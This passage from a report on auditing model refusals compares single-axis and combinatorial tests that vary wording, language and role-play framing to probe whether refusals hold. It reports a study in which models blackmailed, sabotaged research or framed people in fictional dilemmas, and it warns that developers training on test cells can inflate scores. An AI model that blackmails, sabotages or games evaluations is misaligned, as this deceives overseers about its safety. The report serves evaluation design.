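### The case for single-axis tests

Single-axis tests take few runs, and their failures are easy to interpret. If the model refuses a request in English but answers it in Polish, translation is the likely cause. If the model answers a request that was changed in three ways, the cause could be any one of the changes, any pair, or all three together.

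Single-axis tests also found most of the questions that models failed after a change in at least one large experiment. In *M3-Test*, Qwen2.5-VL answered about 1,072 questions correctly in their original form. The 40 single changes made it fail about 532 of these, and the 400 combinations made it fail another 155. Single-axis tests found about 77% of the questions that failed under any change, with a tenth as many runs per question as the combinations. For Qwen3-VL, the share was about 74%.

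An auditor can sensibly run the 13 single-axis cells first and stop if the results are already unacceptable. Good results are a reason to test combinations, so the auditor can then add the other 27 cells of the 40-cell design, followed by the full crossing on the languages and frames that look weakest.

Any of these designs becomes less informative if the developer trains on its cells. Anthropic had a similar problem with a test that gave its models fictional dilemmas in which they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set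 of these answers lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits.

A different dataset, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, generalised better. It had 3 million tokens but improved performance on the test as much as the larger set of test-like scenarios, which had about 85 million. It also produced the best overall result on an automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak.

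That experiment did not vary wording, language or framing, so it supports only a general warning. A developer who trains on the 13 single-change cells may raise the scores there without making the model refuse more often in the other 107. The auditor can guard against this by keeping some cells secret and writing new paraphrases and frames for each audit.

### What each design entitles an auditor to claim

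*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes measuring the share of combinations that a set of tests leaves out, because nobody has shown that the software works correctly on those combinations. Audit reports could include the same measure. They could also follow Moshood and colleagues, who report "no counterexample observed" when their tests find nothing to contradict a developer's safety claim, instead of calling the claim verified.

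Every statement should name the model version, the system message, the source of the requests, the number of runs and the way people or software judged the answers. If the model refused all 200 requests in every tested cell, with one run in each, the auditor could write:

- For 13 cells: "The model refused all 200 requests in their original form and under each of 12 changes applied alone. The audit did not include combined changes, and these results do not show how the model responds to them."
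- For 30 cells: "The model refused all 200 requests in 30 of the 120 possible combinations. These include every pair of the listed wordings, languages and framings at least once. The other 90 combinations remain untested, and some may contain failures that a third change hid."
- For 120 cells: "The model refused all 200 requests in every combination of the listed wordings, languages and framings. For requests sampled in the same way, the 95% upper bound on the share that would get an answer in at least one combination is 1.5%, with one run of each. The bound does not cover repeated attempts, other orders of the changes, or wordings, languages and framings outside the lists."

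If the 40-cell design produced the results in the invented table, the auditors could write this about that combination: "The model refused 190 of 200 requests under each of paraphrase, Polish and role-play alone. It answered 12 of those 190 when all three were combined."

An adaptive search has no fixed list of cells, so its result needs different wording: "A search of 1,000 prompts per model, using the stated method, found no answers that human reviewers confirmed as harmful. A longer search or a different method might find some."
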